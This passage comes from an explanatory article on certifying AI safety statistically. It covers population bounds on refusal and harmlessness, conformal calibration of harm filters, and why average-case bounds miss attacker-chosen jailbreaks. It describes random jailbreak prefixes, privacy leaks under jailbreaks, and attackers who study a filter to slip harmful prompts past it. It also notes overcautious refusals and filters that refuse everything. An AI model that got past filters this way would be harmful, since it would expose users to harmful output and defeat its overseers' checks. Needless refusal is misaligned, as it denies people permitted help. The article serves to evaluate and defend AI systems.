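In the last result, the road was always clear for a right turn, so the wrong answers were refusals to turn, which are overcautious and less dangerous than driving into a barrier. Chaudhary and colleagues nevertheless highlight this result as a critical safety failure. LLaVA's braking results in clear weather are more worrying because the model did worse than chance. Both intervals measure agreement with a specified answer, so what they imply about safety depends on that answer.

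The population also has to resemble the conditions of use. A bound for simulated roads in two kinds of weather doesn't apply to real roads at night. There seems to be no published population bound for refusal or harmlessness in a multimodal model. The same method would work if testers had a random source of image-text requests and a judge with known error rates.

*Lumos* can also combine random prompts with a verifier that examines many possible answers to each prompt. Chaudhary and colleagues used *BEAVER* as the verifier to test whether two small language models revealed private email addresses under random jailbreak prefixes. For Qwen-3-4B, the average bounds on the chance of keeping the address private were 52% and 76%, while sampling one answer per prompt gave 94% to 99%. They explain that the samples reflect only the model's default way of choosing tokens, whereas the verifier covers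 the full range of possible answers.

### Calibrating a filter

The bounds so far measure a finished system. Conformal risk control instead adjusts a system until its expected failure rate is below a chosen limit α. Suppose a filter blocks an answer when a judge's harm score is above a threshold. The developer collects n labelled examples and counts a failure whenever a harmful answer gets through. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced the general method, and *Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the rule for this simple case. The developer chooses the least strict threshold for which

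(failures + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 treats the next, unseen example as if it were a failure. With 999 examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through up to nine harmful answers. For a limit of one in a million, the developer needs 999,999 examples without a failure.

That is a third of what the rule of three requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the sets of examples the developer might have collected. The threshold from one particular set may exceed the limit, whereas the rule of three gives 95% confidence about the model actually tested.

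The method has three conditions. First, the examples and the future case must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *NL2RCtrl* (2026) states this condition in applying the method to control systems. It holds if the cases are independent draws from the same source. Second, a stricter setting must never increase the loss. Blocking more answers satisfies this, but writing a new answer after each block may not, because a stricter filter could block a harmless answer and then let a harmful replacement through. Third, the strictest setting must keep the loss within the limit. A chatbot can always do this by refusing everything, so the guarantee means little unless the refusal rate for good requests is also reported.

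Some systems don't have a suitable threshold, so *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adjusts how likely a system is to take each action. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) controls the average loss in the worst cases, which matters when a few failures are much more serious than the rest. It still requires exchangeable examples.

Choosing among several filters requires another correction, because the one with the fewest failures may have been lucky. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) tests different instructions for a judge on the same malicious inputs and divides the permitted chance of error among the instructions. With 20 instructions and no missed attacks, this raises the 95% bound from about 3/n to 6/n. *C-SafeGen* (2026) applies a similar correction when it certifies several text-generation settings.

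### When the attacker picks the prompt

A population bound limits an average, so a few very bad prompts hardly affect it. Suppose a population contains a trillion prompts and exactly one in a million always produces a harmful answer. A bound slightly above one in a million is then correct, but a million prompts work as jailbreaks. An attacker needs only one, and can reuse it at will and post it online for others.

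The random prefixes in the bias tests show how small the probability of a particular attack can be. If a prefix has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10^90 possible prefixes. The population includes every jailbreak of that length, but the chance of drawing a particular one is about 10^−90. An optimised jailbreak image is similarly unlikely to appear in a random sample of holiday photos. Chaudhary and colleagues state that their certificates describe average behaviour, not the worst case.

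A tester can include an attack strategy in the population, as Wang and colleagues did with questions that adapt to refusals. The bound then covers attackers who follow that strategy, but a better strategy needs a new test. Conformal risk control has the same limitation, because an attacker who studies the filter can write prompts unlike those in the calibration set.

A lower bound on the failure rate over random prompts still holds against an attacker, who can always draw prompts from the tested population and so succeed at least as often. If DeepSeek-R1 fails in at least 72% of random conversations about a particular goal, a skilled attacker can do at least that well, apart from any errors by the judge. *BEAVER* provides similar evidence for secure coding, where at least 27% of the prompts were risky for every model tested, at 95% confidence.

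VALID's upper bound also holds because it allows for the worst possible prompt. But it covers only one attempt to get one exact answer, and an attacker can try many times and accept many different answers.

A tester could combine a population bound with certificates for individual inputs. Suppose 300 randomly drawn harmful requests all received a certificate that the model would refuse them under any small change to the image. By the rule of three, the tester could be 95% confident that at least 99% of such requests would receive one. An attacker could still look for a request without a certificate.
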